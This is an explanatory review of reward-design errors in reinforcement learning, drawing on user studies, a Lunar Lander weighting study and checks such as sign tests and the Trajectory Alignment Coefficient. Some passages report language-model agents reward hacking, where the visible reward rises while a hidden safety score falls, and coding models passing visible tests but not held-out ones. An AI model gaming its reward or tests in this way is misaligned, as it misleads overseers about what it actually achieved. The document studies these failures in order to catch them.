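The original gap therefore reflects a misunderstanding of goals more than skill at writing rewards. Rani and colleagues interpret the last version as evidence that including actions had helped people write rewards. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the table, where the share of correct rewards was higher without actions. The last version also used only one of the three tasks, so the comparison can't cleanly show whether including actions helped or hurt.

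The 47% happens to equal the share of Booth and colleagues' participants who encoded their task, but the two figures measure different things. Rani and colleagues' tasks are deterministic, and the agent cannot get stuck in a loop. It can't wait by the water collecting 0.5 per step, so their participants had little opportunity to make P23's error. They also copied a behaviour they had just seen, whereas P23 had to work out the best behaviour.

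The standard for a correct reward was also more lenient in that it allowed other behaviour to score as well as the behaviour in the video, as happened with four of the 21 correct rewards. A reward of zero everywhere would pass too, because it scores every behaviour equally. If a correct reward had to single out the behaviour in the video, the share of correct rewards would fall from 47% to 38%.

In a separate test, 15 other people saw a finished goal or reward and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. Choosing among three videos is easier than filling in a table of scores, so these figures are not comparable with the 47%. Still, they suggest that people can often tell what behaviour a reward will produce when they can see the alternatives, at least in tasks without loops.

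Most participants preferred goals anyway. Writing a reward took about 1.8 times as long as writing a goal and required more mental effort, and 87% of participants found goals easier to specify.

### Eight weights for a lunar lander

Experienced practitioners make sign and relative-weight errors too, as a recent study shows. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 people with advanced degrees who use reinforcement learning in their work to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. The participants watched 15 pairs of video clips, each marked with an expert's preference, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. After each change, they saw the return of every clip under their reward. Six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert.

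Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each person's final reward and tested them in 125 landings. The table shows five of the eight weights for six of the participants. C stands for the group without the score and A for the group with it.

| Participant | Distance | Side engine | Main engine | Crash | Safe landing | Landed on the pad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −10 | 10 | 0% |
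| C3 | −55.5 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 0% |
| C4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −10 | 10 | 0% |
| C5 | −2,000 | −1 | −1 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 99% |
| A2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 100% |
| A3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0% |

Muslimani and colleagues do not comment on the signs, but by their definitions, three of these rewards appear to have the wrong sign on important terms. The distance term measures the change in distance to the pad, so a negative weight rewards approaching it. C4 and A3 chose positive weights, which reward the lander for moving away. The paper's heading for this term is "Progress toward the landing pad", which makes a positive weight look sensible. If the participants saw the same heading, it may have misled them.

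C3 gives the lander a reward of 20 for crashing. The positive engine weights are probably worse, because the lander gets 5 for every step on which it fires a side engine. Twenty such steps are worth as much as a safe landing, so the lander can get more reward by hovering than by landing.

None of the three rewards produced a landing. A sign error in a minor term was harmless by comparison. A2 rewarded acceleration by giving changes in speed a weight of +0.1, and the agent still landed on the pad every time. These changes largely cancel out over an episode, as they do in the speed term of the CARLA reward.

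C1's reward has no obvious sign error, and its weights for distance, crashing, landing and leg contact with the ground are identical to A2's. Yet C1's reward led to no landings, while A2's led to a landing every time. The two rewards differ in their engine penalties and in their weights for speed and tilt, but the speed and tilt terms also measure changes, so they cannot accumulate. C1 subtracted 0.1 per step for each engine firing. An agent that fires both engines for 100 steps therefore loses 20, which is the entire difference between a crash and a safe landing. The engine penalty is the most likely reason for the failure, though Muslimani and colleagues did not test this by changing one weight at a time.

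The successful rewards varied widely. Four participants' agents landed at least 99% of the time, and the landing bonus in their rewards ranged from half the distance weight to 100 times the distance weight. This fits the wide range of workable weights in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, but a per-step penalty of 0.1 was probably enough to ruin C1's reward.

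The study had only 11 participants, too few to estimate how common these errors are. The participants never saw an agent trained on their weights during the session. If C4 had seen one, they would presumably have noticed the lander flying away from the pad. The participants did put considerable effort into the weights, however, and each made between 5 (A2) and 89 revisions.

Setting numbers may be an unnatural way to express priorities. Shi and Knox propose asking people which of two complete outcomes they prefer and calculating the weights from the answers, so that nobody has to work out directly how much of one goal to trade for another. Practitioners seem to want more than numbers even when the rewards are already written. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners chose between finished reward functions, and 64% of them least liked the condition that showed only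 the reward. Having a language model write the reward function does not reliably help. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill found in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) that a model given an extremely detailed description of the intended reward often wrote one that was no better aligned than a reward written without any description.

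## Why do these errors go unnoticed when training looks successful?

Designers usually follow training on a learning curve, which plots the agent's average return as it gains experience. The return is calculated with the same reward function that the agent trains on, so any error in the function also affects the curve. A rising curve shows that the learning algorithm is working, but the curve would also rise if a term had the wrong sign, as presumably happened in OpenAI's sign-flipped GPT-2 run.

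### Two curves for the same car

Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 per metre on a 500-metre route and loses 0.5 at every 0.1-second step. The designer wants a crash penalty of 5,000 but writes 100, which looks large next to 1 and 0.5. The table follows this hypothetical car through training and assumes that every crash happens halfway along the route.

| Checkpoint | Time for a completed trip | Trips that end in a crash | Average return as written (penalty 100) | Average return as intended (penalty 5,000) |
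|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 s | 40% | 0 | −1,960 |
| 2 | 80 s | 10% | 85 | −405 |
| 3 | 70 s | 1% | 148 | 99 |
| 4 | 50 s | 4% | 241 | 45 |
| 5 | 40 s | 8% | 280 | −112 |

Both returns rise up to the third checkpoint because the car is learning to drive. After that, the car increases its return under the reward as written by driving faster, even though it crashes more often. Saving ten seconds adds 50 to the return of a trip. One more crash per hundred trips lowers the average return by a little over 2 under the reward as written, including the reward lost from the unfinished half of the trip, but by more than 51 under the intended reward.

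The designer sees only the return computed from the faulty reward function, and that return rises at every checkpoint. Counting crashes would help, but a small test can miss a change in the crash rate. If the car crashes on 4% of drives, a test of 50 drives will include no crashes about one time in eight.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) reports an agent that scored 23 on its training reward after 500 episodes. It scored 0 out of a possible 4 on the intended reward, which had stayed near zero throughout training. A second agent, trained with an added constraint, also scored 23 on the training reward but scored 2 on the intended reward, so comparing their training rewards would not have revealed the difference. The flaw seems to be in what the reward measures rather than in a weight, but a wrong weight can cause the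 same kind of gap between training reward and intended reward.

The pattern also appears when the agent is a language model. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested such agents on small grid tasks that score safety separately from the visible reward. Training on the visible reward reliably raised it, but the hidden safety score did not improve and sometimes got worse.

The curve is still useful for comparing stages of one training run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward and revises it based on the training results. The paper tested 30 variations on these systems, and only four clearly helped. One was to keep the version of the agent with the highest return under its own training reward, instead of the last version. So a higher point on the curve often means a better agent, as it does up to the third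 checkpoint in the table.

If a paper reports how often a car crashes but not its return, readers also can't tell whether the learning algorithm or the reward function is at fault. When a car crashes often, a low return means the algorithm has probably failed to find a good policy, while a high return makes a flawed reward function the more likely explanation. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in eight of the ten driving papers they examined closely, and only three of those eight reported returns. The others used measures such as success rates.

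### What does trial and error leave behind?

If the curve doesn't reveal an error, the designer has to notice it in the agent's behaviour. Most designers work this way. All eight driving teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had started with a weighted sum and changed the weights or terms until the agent behaved satisfactorily. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of the 24 practitioners had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Both groups are small, but the practice is almost certainly common.

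Trial and error does remove obvious faults. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In one, a programmer rewarded an agent in the game Pokémon Red for reaching screens it had not seen before. This seemed to work at first, because the agent quickly left the starting room. But then it stayed near animated water and flowers, where the changing picture kept counting as new. After the programmer raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

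That fault was easy to find because the agent stopped making progress. If the threshold had been a little higher from the start, the animations would have counted as new only occasionally. The agent might then have explored the map while wasting some time beside every pond, and the programmer might have accepted that as ordinary inefficiency.

Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest this is because designers notice such loopholes during trial and error and change the reward. They did find a milder one in the racing game, where Jaritz and colleagues rewarded the car for staying near the centre of the track. Jaritz and colleagues reported that this was partly why the car did not take the best line. The car still raced, so the fault limited its performance without making the training look like a failure.

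Designers can also miss failures that are rare. If a badly weighted reward leads to a crash in one run out of 1,000, a designer who watches 50 runs has about a 5% chance of seeing one. Other failures occur only in situations the designer never tries. In the Hungry Thirsty study, some rewards worked only if food and water were close together, and each newly trained agent got a random placement of the two. Participants had to train at least three agents. If all 12 placements were equally likely, someone who trained exactly three had about a 30% chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners.

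People who watch the agent can also make changes that do not correct the reward. About half of the participants in that study named a specific fault at least once before changing their reward, but others relied on guesses or on things they had heard. One participant, P25, had "heard that reward scaling is pretty important".

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tracked how far a language model's reward functions were from the hand-written reference reward for each task as the model revised them. It compared each round's best reward with the reference using EPIC distance, which is 0 for two rewards that have the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On ten robot-arm tasks with four methods, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in only one of 40 combinations, and it rose in ten. The model's first rewards were already fairly close to the reference, at about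 0.2 to 0.3. Distance also had almost no relation to how well the trained robots scored. Revision can therefore produce better-performing agents without bringing the reward any closer to the reference.

Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when a designer is tuning a shaping term that is separate from the true reward, or correcting the true reward after an agent's behaviour reveals something new about what people want from the task. They object when a designer changes the definition of the task because one agent has trouble learning it.

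### How closely do rewards fit one learner?

A designer who keeps changing a reward until one agent learns well may end up with a reward that suits only that agent. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting. They define a reward as overfit to a learning setup (an algorithm, its settings and a task) if some other reward does worse in that setup but better on average across a wider range of setups.

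They tested the idea on the larger Hungry Thirsty grid with 5,196 reward functions, each a different choice of the four values. They had already removed rewards whose best policy was obviously to keep drinking. They trained a Q-learning agent on each reward ten times, for 2,000 episodes each time, and scored it by the total number of steps on which it was fed during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again.

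The comparison between algorithms used only 107 rewards, because the neural-network methods (PPO, A2C and DDQN) take much longer to train. Participants in the user study had written these rewards, all of which were valid in easy placements.

The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ignoring ties, a correlation of τ means that the two rankings order a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of rewards the same way.

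| Setups compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
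| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |

Knowing which of two rewards works better at γ = 0.99 predicts which works better at γ = 0.8 hardly better than chance. Knowing which works better with one algorithm is similarly uninformative about another for most pairs of algorithms, though these figures are less certain because they come from only 107 rewards.

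The true correlations may be somewhat higher, because an average of ten training runs is noisy and noise pulls a rank correlation towards zero. One repeated test shows how large the noise can be. Booth and colleagues retested a reward that had scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, because this was one of the largest gaps in the experiment. After 30 more training runs with each algorithm, the new estimates were centred on about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap had shrunk by almost half, though it was still large and statistically significant.

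These scores measure how well an agent learns from a reward function, not which policy is optimal under it. One reward function gives 0.1 when the agent is fed and not thirsty, and −1 in every other state. The agent can improve its return only by eating, so the best policy is essentially the same at discount factors of γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99. Yet across 1,000 training runs, the score was about 94,000 at γ = 0.8 and about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. This may be because an endless series of −1s is worth −5 at γ = 0.8 and −100 at γ = 0.99, and a value of −100 takes longer to learn.

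The user study found the same problem in rewards that people had chosen themselves. Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in easy placements. They trained DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward these participants had tried. Fifteen of the 22 had dropped a reward that, with at least one algorithm, beat their final choice by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of at least four per episode.

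With DDQN, P20's reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] scored 138,092, but P20 dropped it and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Dividing the final reward by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the dropped one. By the same estimate as for P23's reward, fetching food is worthwhile up to a distance of 16 steps under the dropped reward and 15 under the final one. The two rewards therefore describe nearly the same task, and the score most likely collapsed because DDQN's standard settings did not work with rewards about 100 times as large.

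The 15 out of 22 figure may overstate how often people tune a reward to their own algorithm. With about four rewards per person and three algorithms, each final choice faced around nine comparisons, and losing one was enough to be counted among the 15. The researchers also replaced each participant's algorithm and settings with standard ones, so they did not test whether the final reward was the best in the participant's own setup. The result does show that a reward someone settled on after trial and error often transfers poorly.

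The same problem has occurred on a much larger task. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk, using a reward that earlier researchers had probably tuned for PPO. With the same reward, PPO produced a natural walk, but the new algorithm, FastTD3, produced abrupt arm movements that made the result unusable on a real robot. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth walk, but they made PPO learn slowly and produce a walk too slow to be useful.

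The explanation for this result depends on which walk has the higher return under the original reward. If it is the walk with jerking arms, the penalties were always too small and PPO had not found the higher-return behaviour. If it is the natural walk, FastTD3 failed to find the best policy. In either case, a good walk from PPO was not enough to show that the weights were right.

### Does a stronger learner find more flaws?

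A reward function can make bad behaviour optimal without the agent ever discovering that behaviour. The designer then sees acceptable behaviour and has no reason to question the reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often cause this by tuning the reward on short training runs and then training the final agent for longer.

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested how stronger learners behave under the nine faulty rewards described earlier. They made the neural network 100 to 10,000 times larger, and in some tasks varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations. More capable agents often collected more of the faulty reward and less of the intended one. In four of the nine cases, the intended reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

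In one of these cases, a car had to merge onto a highway. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed because other cars didn't have to make room, but left the car's passengers stuck. The fault in this reward was that it measured speed instead of commute time, not that a weight was wrong. But there was also a sudden drop with the misweighted lane-change reward.

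An early check could easily have suggested that the reward function was sound. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the faulty and the intended reward across 30 runs of an agent that had completed less than 1% of its training, and again for the trained agent. The correlation was lower after training but usually still strongly positive, even in cases where the intended reward had fallen. A positive correlation means that, among the runs an agent currently produces, those with more of the faulty reward tend to have more of the intended reward. It doesn't show what a stronger agent will do once it finds behaviour that none of those runs contain.

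Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used several of the same environments in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method repairs a hand-written reward by adding a learned correction, based on simulated judgements of which of two trajectories is better. They then trained agents on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin-dosing task it eventually deteriorated, because the reward still had a flaw after several rounds of correction that only longer training exposed.

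*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in language models that write software. The models could see one set of tests but not a second, held-out set. Nearly all of them did very well on the visible tests. The gap between visible and held-out scores was smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one.

This result probably does not carry over to a driving agent trained from scratch. A coding model reads a written specification, and *SpecBench* attributes the trend partly to stronger models being better at inferring what the tests are for. The driving agent has only the reward as information about what the designer intended, so a more capable agent is mainly better at finding policies with a higher return, whether or not the designer would like them.

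Reward errors can also go unnoticed when the learning algorithm is strong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a modest version of PPO for its robot-arm tasks because a stronger algorithm solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward. Success with a strong algorithm on an easy task therefore gives little information about the weights. Success with a weak algorithm on a hard task can also be misleading, because the algorithm may not have found the flaw yet.

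### What do published papers leave out?

Readers could catch an error that a paper's authors missed only if the paper gives enough information to calculate returns. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only CIRL gave all the details.

Each missing number can change the conclusion. At the intersection, where a step lasts 0.2 seconds, the total penalty for waiting 20 seconds is a tenth of the penalty for a collision. With the same weights and steps of 0.02 seconds, the two penalties would be equal. A reader who knows both weights but not the step length can't tell which of these tasks the agent faced.

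Papers also tend to present shaping and the true reward as one formula. None of the eight driving papers with shaping terms explicitly separated them from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping. Readers then have no statement of the intended task to compare the numbers with.

Knox and colleagues suspect that papers with incomplete reporting also tend to have worse rewards, because writing out every detail might alert researchers to a problem. Their sample, in which only CIRL is complete, can't settle this. CIRL's reward ranks a crash above a parked car, so full reporting did not prevent that error, though it did make the error possible to find without contacting the researchers.

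### High scores for hopping backwards

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, tested the assumption that a reward from a widely used benchmark is safer than a newly written one because many people have trained agents on it. The study used two HumanoidBench tasks, in which a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. The agents trained on rewards that a language model had written, and the researchers scored them with the benchmark's hand-designed reference reward.

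Of 67 trained policies, nine reached more than 75% of the reference reward. The robots flailed wildly, and two people who rated videos of the movement judged all nine policies unnatural. To check that this was not an oddity of training, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both scored about as well.

The two raters co-wrote the paper and knew the study's purpose, but they didn't know which method had produced each video. Their naturalness ratings agreed only moderately across all the benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The HumanoidBench result is much less doubtful, because 70 of the 73 ratings were the lowest possible score. The scripted policies are stronger evidence than the ratings, since few people would call hopping backwards a normal walk.

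The benchmark's reward multiplies scores for posture, forward speed and gentle control instead of adding weighted terms, and a robot that hops backwards at the right speed probably exploits something the formula does not measure. These results therefore do not show that the benchmark has a wrong weight.

A result from Assistax, a benchmark for robots that assist patients, is closer to a weighting problem. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reward includes terms for contact force, but they evidently did not lower the score enough. The cause could be the form of those terms as well as their weights.

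A designer who saw only the score would have missed this, and watching video might not have helped much. Contact force is hard to see, and people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task matched the benchmark score only weakly for Assistax (a correlation of 0.36), compared with 0.78 for robot arms. A language model that judged images of the robots was least accurate on the policies with high benchmark scores, so having a model inspect the robots would not reliably solve the problem either.

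### Is an error harmless if the agent performs well?

An error in the reward function hardly matters once the agent has stopped learning, provided that the designer has measured its performance separately from the reward and under the conditions in which people will use it. People use the trained agent, not its reward function. If a car drives safely and comfortably, it hardly matters whether the collision penalty was 10 or 10,000 during training. Many wrong weights also leave the best policy unchanged, so correcting them would make no difference.

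The objection is weaker if the evidence of good performance is the return or a few test runs. In the invented driving example, the agent at the last checkpoint has the highest return and completes 92% of its trips, which could look like a good result for a difficult route. But it is eight times as likely to crash as the agent at the third checkpoint.

Researchers may also keep the same reward function when they retrain with more data, switch algorithms or move to a longer route, or they may copy it into another project. The humanoid's arm movements and the deterioration in the insulin task both appeared after a change like this. A faulty reward might work for years and then fail when someone improves the learning algorithm, and that person would naturally suspect the new algorithm first.

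Researchers also use published rewards to compare algorithms. If a researcher tuned the reward while using one algorithm, the comparison favours that algorithm. The same bias affects tests that remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it helps. Performance may fall simply because the researcher tuned the reward with that component present.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, a task reward that specifies the task and a training reward that is treated as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can then change the training reward freely, including by trial and error, as long as the resulting agent does well on the task reward. An odd weight in the training reward would be harmless if the agent passed that test, but an error in the task reward would still matter because every agent would be judged by it.

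## Which checks catch these errors, and how well?

Some checks on a hand-written reward need no training and take a few minutes. Others require someone to rank trajectories, solve a simplified task or run thousands of planning problems. The quick checks would have caught most of the documented errors, but each misses some kinds.

### Hand-written trajectories with a known order

A designer can describe a few trajectories, rank them by preference, and check whether their returns put them in the same order. The crash-versus-parked test does this with two trajectories.

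The table applies the invented reward for a 500-metre route to five drives. The reward adds 1 per metre, subtracts 0.5 times the acceleration at each step, and subtracts a collision penalty, here set to 1,000. Most people would rank the drives in the order listed, with no preference between the two crashes. Each of the last three columns contains one deliberate error.

| Drive | No deliberate error | Discomfort added, not subtracted | Distance in km, not metres | Collision penalty of 100 |
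|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives smoothly | 400 | 600 | −99.5 | 400 |
| Arrives jerkily | 0 | 1,000 | −499.5 | 0 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes after 250 m | −800 | −700 | −1,050 | 100 |
| Crashes after 450 m | −640 | −460 | −1,090 | 260 |

The check can catch all three kinds of error, but only if the list contains the right pair. Only comparing the smooth arrival with the jerky one reveals the sign error. Comparing either arrival with the parked car reveals the scale error, and comparing a crash with either the parked car or the jerky arrival reveals the relative-weight error. A designer who listed only a smooth arrival, a parked car and a crash would miss the sign error. The check also finds a fault in the column with no deliberate error, where a jerky arrival is worth no more than staying parked.

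The list can include uncertain outcomes. In an example from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a safe drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, which is the right order. But a car that crashes on one drive in ten averages 4 per drive, so it scores higher than the parked car, even though most people would rather leave it parked.

### A sign test for each term

A unit test is a short program that checks one piece of code whenever someone changes it. To test a term's sign, the program takes a recorded trajectory, makes one measurement worse, and checks that the return falls.

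The test should use the complete reward, not just the function that calculates the term. In the refactoring example, where the discomfort function returns −3 and the calling code still subtracts it, a test of the function alone may pass if the test's author expects a negative number. A test of the complete reward fails because more discomfort now raises the return. The test should also cover a whole trajectory. Otherwise, it would miss the error in the CARLA lane penalty, which the car gets back when it returns to its own lane.

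Muslimani and colleagues collected Lunar Lander rewards from 11 participants, and six of the final rewards led to a landing on the pad in fewer than one attempt in five. Sign tests would have flagged the three with reversed signs, along with A2's harmless bonus for acceleration.

The other three poor rewards would have passed. A sign test can't detect scale or relative-weight errors, because penalties of 0.001 and 1,000 both lower the return. But it takes almost no effort, and a version with one cheerful and one hostile text would probably have exposed OpenAI's flipped reward before training began.

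### A log of what each term contributes

At the end of each trajectory, the training code can record every term's contribution wᵢFᵢ and its share of the total:

|wᵢFᵢ| / Σⱼ |wⱼFⱼ|

For the smooth arrival with no deliberate error, progress contributes 500 and discomfort −100, so their shares are 83% and 17%. If the simulator reports kilometres instead of metres, progress's share falls to 0.5%, which a designer should notice immediately. If the log keeps the signs, it also reveals many sign errors, because a penalty with the wrong sign has a positive total.

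The log is least useful for rare events. A collision term contributes nothing to a drive without a crash, whether its weight is 100 or 1,000, so logs of successful drives can't show whether that weight is right. A term can also make up a large share of the reward without affecting a decision, as progress does when both cars arrive.

Subtracting one drive's log from another's is more useful. If the car crashes halfway in one drive and stays parked in the other, the designer can immediately see that the reward of 250 for progress outweighs the collision penalty of 100.

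The log must contain the same numbers that the program adds to compute the reward. This was not always the case in Gymnasium's Ant task. Checking that the logged terms add up to the reward at every step should catch this error.

### An exact solution of a small version

Value iteration can catch sign, scale and relative-weight errors that change the best policy, even if nobody predicted the bad behaviour. Booth and colleagues used it to test the Hungry Thirsty rewards.

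The small version must still be long enough for the terms to accumulate as they do in the full task. Of the 30 rewards in that study, 25 were valid when food and water were as close together as possible, but only 14 were valid when they were as far apart as possible. A designer who solved only the closest placement would have approved at least 11 rewards that fail in the farthest one.

The method also needs much more computation as the problem grows. If a designer allows 100 positions and 20 speeds per car, one car has 2,000 possible states, two cars have 4 million combinations, and three have 8 billion. Someone still has to judge whether the resulting policy is good, either by watching it or by using a task metric.

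### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced in 2025 in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, summarises how well a reward's order of trajectories agrees with a person's. It is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that adjusts for ties, and it also runs from −1 to 1:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

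The five drives above form ten pairs. With a collision penalty of 100, the reward correctly puts the smooth arrival above the other four drives, so P = 4. It wrongly puts both crashes above the jerky arrival and the parked car, so Q = 4. The jerky arrival and the parked car tie only under the reward, and the two crashes tie only for the person, so X₀ and Y₀ are both 1:

σ = (4 − 4) / √(9 × 9) = 0

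| Reward | P | Q | X₀ | Y₀ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberate error | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Discomfort added | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Distance in km | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Collision penalty of 100 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The coefficient depends on which drives are in the list. Without the jerky arrival, the reward with the flipped discomfort term would score 0.91, the same as the reward with no deliberate error.

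It also counts all mistakes equally, however serious they are. With ten pairs and no ties, a reward function that gets one pair wrong scores 0.8, whether it ranks a jerky ride above a smooth one or a crash above a parked car.

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant leaves the coefficient unchanged. So does the shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless, as long as the trajectories compared start from the same distribution of states. These changes therefore cause no false alarms, but the coefficient also cannot detect an overall scale that makes learning difficult.

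The main requirement is a person's time. In the Hungry Thirsty task, scores from 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, and using 25 trajectories raised this to 0.93. Ranking 12 trajectories determines the order within 66 pairs, and ranking 25 does so for 300.

### Do people choose better rewards with the score?

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners were given an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between pairs of finished Hungry Thirsty rewards. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also saw each reward's coefficient, they were right 93% of the time, or 95% if they also saw a plot comparing the expert's ranking with the reward's.

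The 41% improvement reported in the paper is relative. If each person made four choices per condition, the rates correspond to 29 and 41 correct choices out of 44, an increase of about 27 percentage points.

This was an easy test of the score. The "expert" ranking came from the same task metric that determined which reward was better, so it contained no human error. In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained on the worse reward were fed for fewer than two of the 200 steps on average. One such pair differed only in the value for being hungry but not thirsty. Agents were fed for about 32 steps when this value was 0 and about one step when it was 1.5.

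Choosing took about 11 minutes without the score and about 6 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. These times exclude ranking the trajectories.

In their Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on the harder task of setting weights. Participants C1 to C5 worked without the score, and A1 to A6 worked with it. The table shows the coefficient of each final reward, how often agents trained on that reward landed on the pad, and how many times the participant adjusted the weights.

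| Participant | Coefficient | Landed on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| C2 | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| C3 | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| C4 | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| C5 | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| A1 | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| A2 | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| A3 | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| A4 | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| A5 | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| A6 | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

The average success rate was 0.63 with the score and 0.20 without it. The standard errors are 0.18 and 0.20, so the difference of 0.43 has a standard error of about 0.27. Only C5 had any success without the score, and if one more person in that group had succeeded, the group's average would have doubled to about 0.40. Muslimani and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042 from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how much the score helps.

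Participants who had the score made only slightly fewer adjustments on average (44 compared with 50), but they rated their workload lower, at 2.8 instead of 4.1 on a seven-point scale.

The three lowest coefficients belong to C3, C4 and A3, whose rewards have the wrong sign on an important term. The coefficient is less informative in the middle of the range. C1's reward never produced a landing, yet its coefficient of 0.68 was higher than the 0.62 for A2's reward, which always did. If the coefficients use all 148 pairs of clips that the expert judged, as appears to be the case, C1's reward matched the expert's judgment on about 124 pairs and A2's on about 120.

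The clips may not have revealed the problem with C1's engine penalties. When a crash was inevitable, the expert preferred crashing quickly to hovering first, so a heavy engine penalty could lead to many of the same choices.

A4's reward gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. An agent that has never landed therefore gets no reward to learn from, even though no sign or ratio was wrong. Ties reduce the coefficient only mildly, so a reward that orders half the pairs correctly and ties the other half scores √0.5, or about 0.71.

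A3 had access to the score and still submitted a reward function that scored 0.42. A designer can see from a low score that something is wrong, but not which weight to change, and Muslimani and colleagues suggest adapting the coefficient to individual terms. A sign test would already have identified the faulty term in A3's case.

Muslimani and colleagues also had an algorithm choose the weights, using a smooth version of the coefficient and the expert's 148 comparisons. Agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained with rewards from participants who saw the score. Agents trained with the task's standard hand-written reward did so 100% of the time, so an algorithm's weights are not necessarily better than ones carefully chosen by hand.

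### Designing for one environment at a time

A reward can work in one environment and fail in another, as many of the Hungry Thirsty rewards did. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and then combine them. Their algorithm assumes only that each reward produces good behaviour in the environment the designer wrote it for:

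P(θ̃ | θ, M) ∝ exp[β R(ξ̃; θ)]

Here θ̃ denotes the weights the designer wrote for environment M, and ξ̃ is the best trajectory under those weights. R(ξ̃; θ) is what that trajectory would earn if the true weights were θ, and β is the designer's reliability. Multiplying these probabilities across environments shows which true weights fit what the designer wrote in all of them. The robot then plans with the average of the plausible weights.

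For example, the method would count P23's Hungry Thirsty reward as evidence only about food close to the water. P23 would have to write another reward for food further away, where fewer rewards work. People take longer to write rewards for such environments, but Ratner and colleagues point out that those rewards are also more informative.

They tested the method with 30 people on a grid task and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person, a vase and a table. On average, designing a reward separately for each environment took 51% less time than writing one reward for all of them. It also reduced regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, by 70% in new environments.

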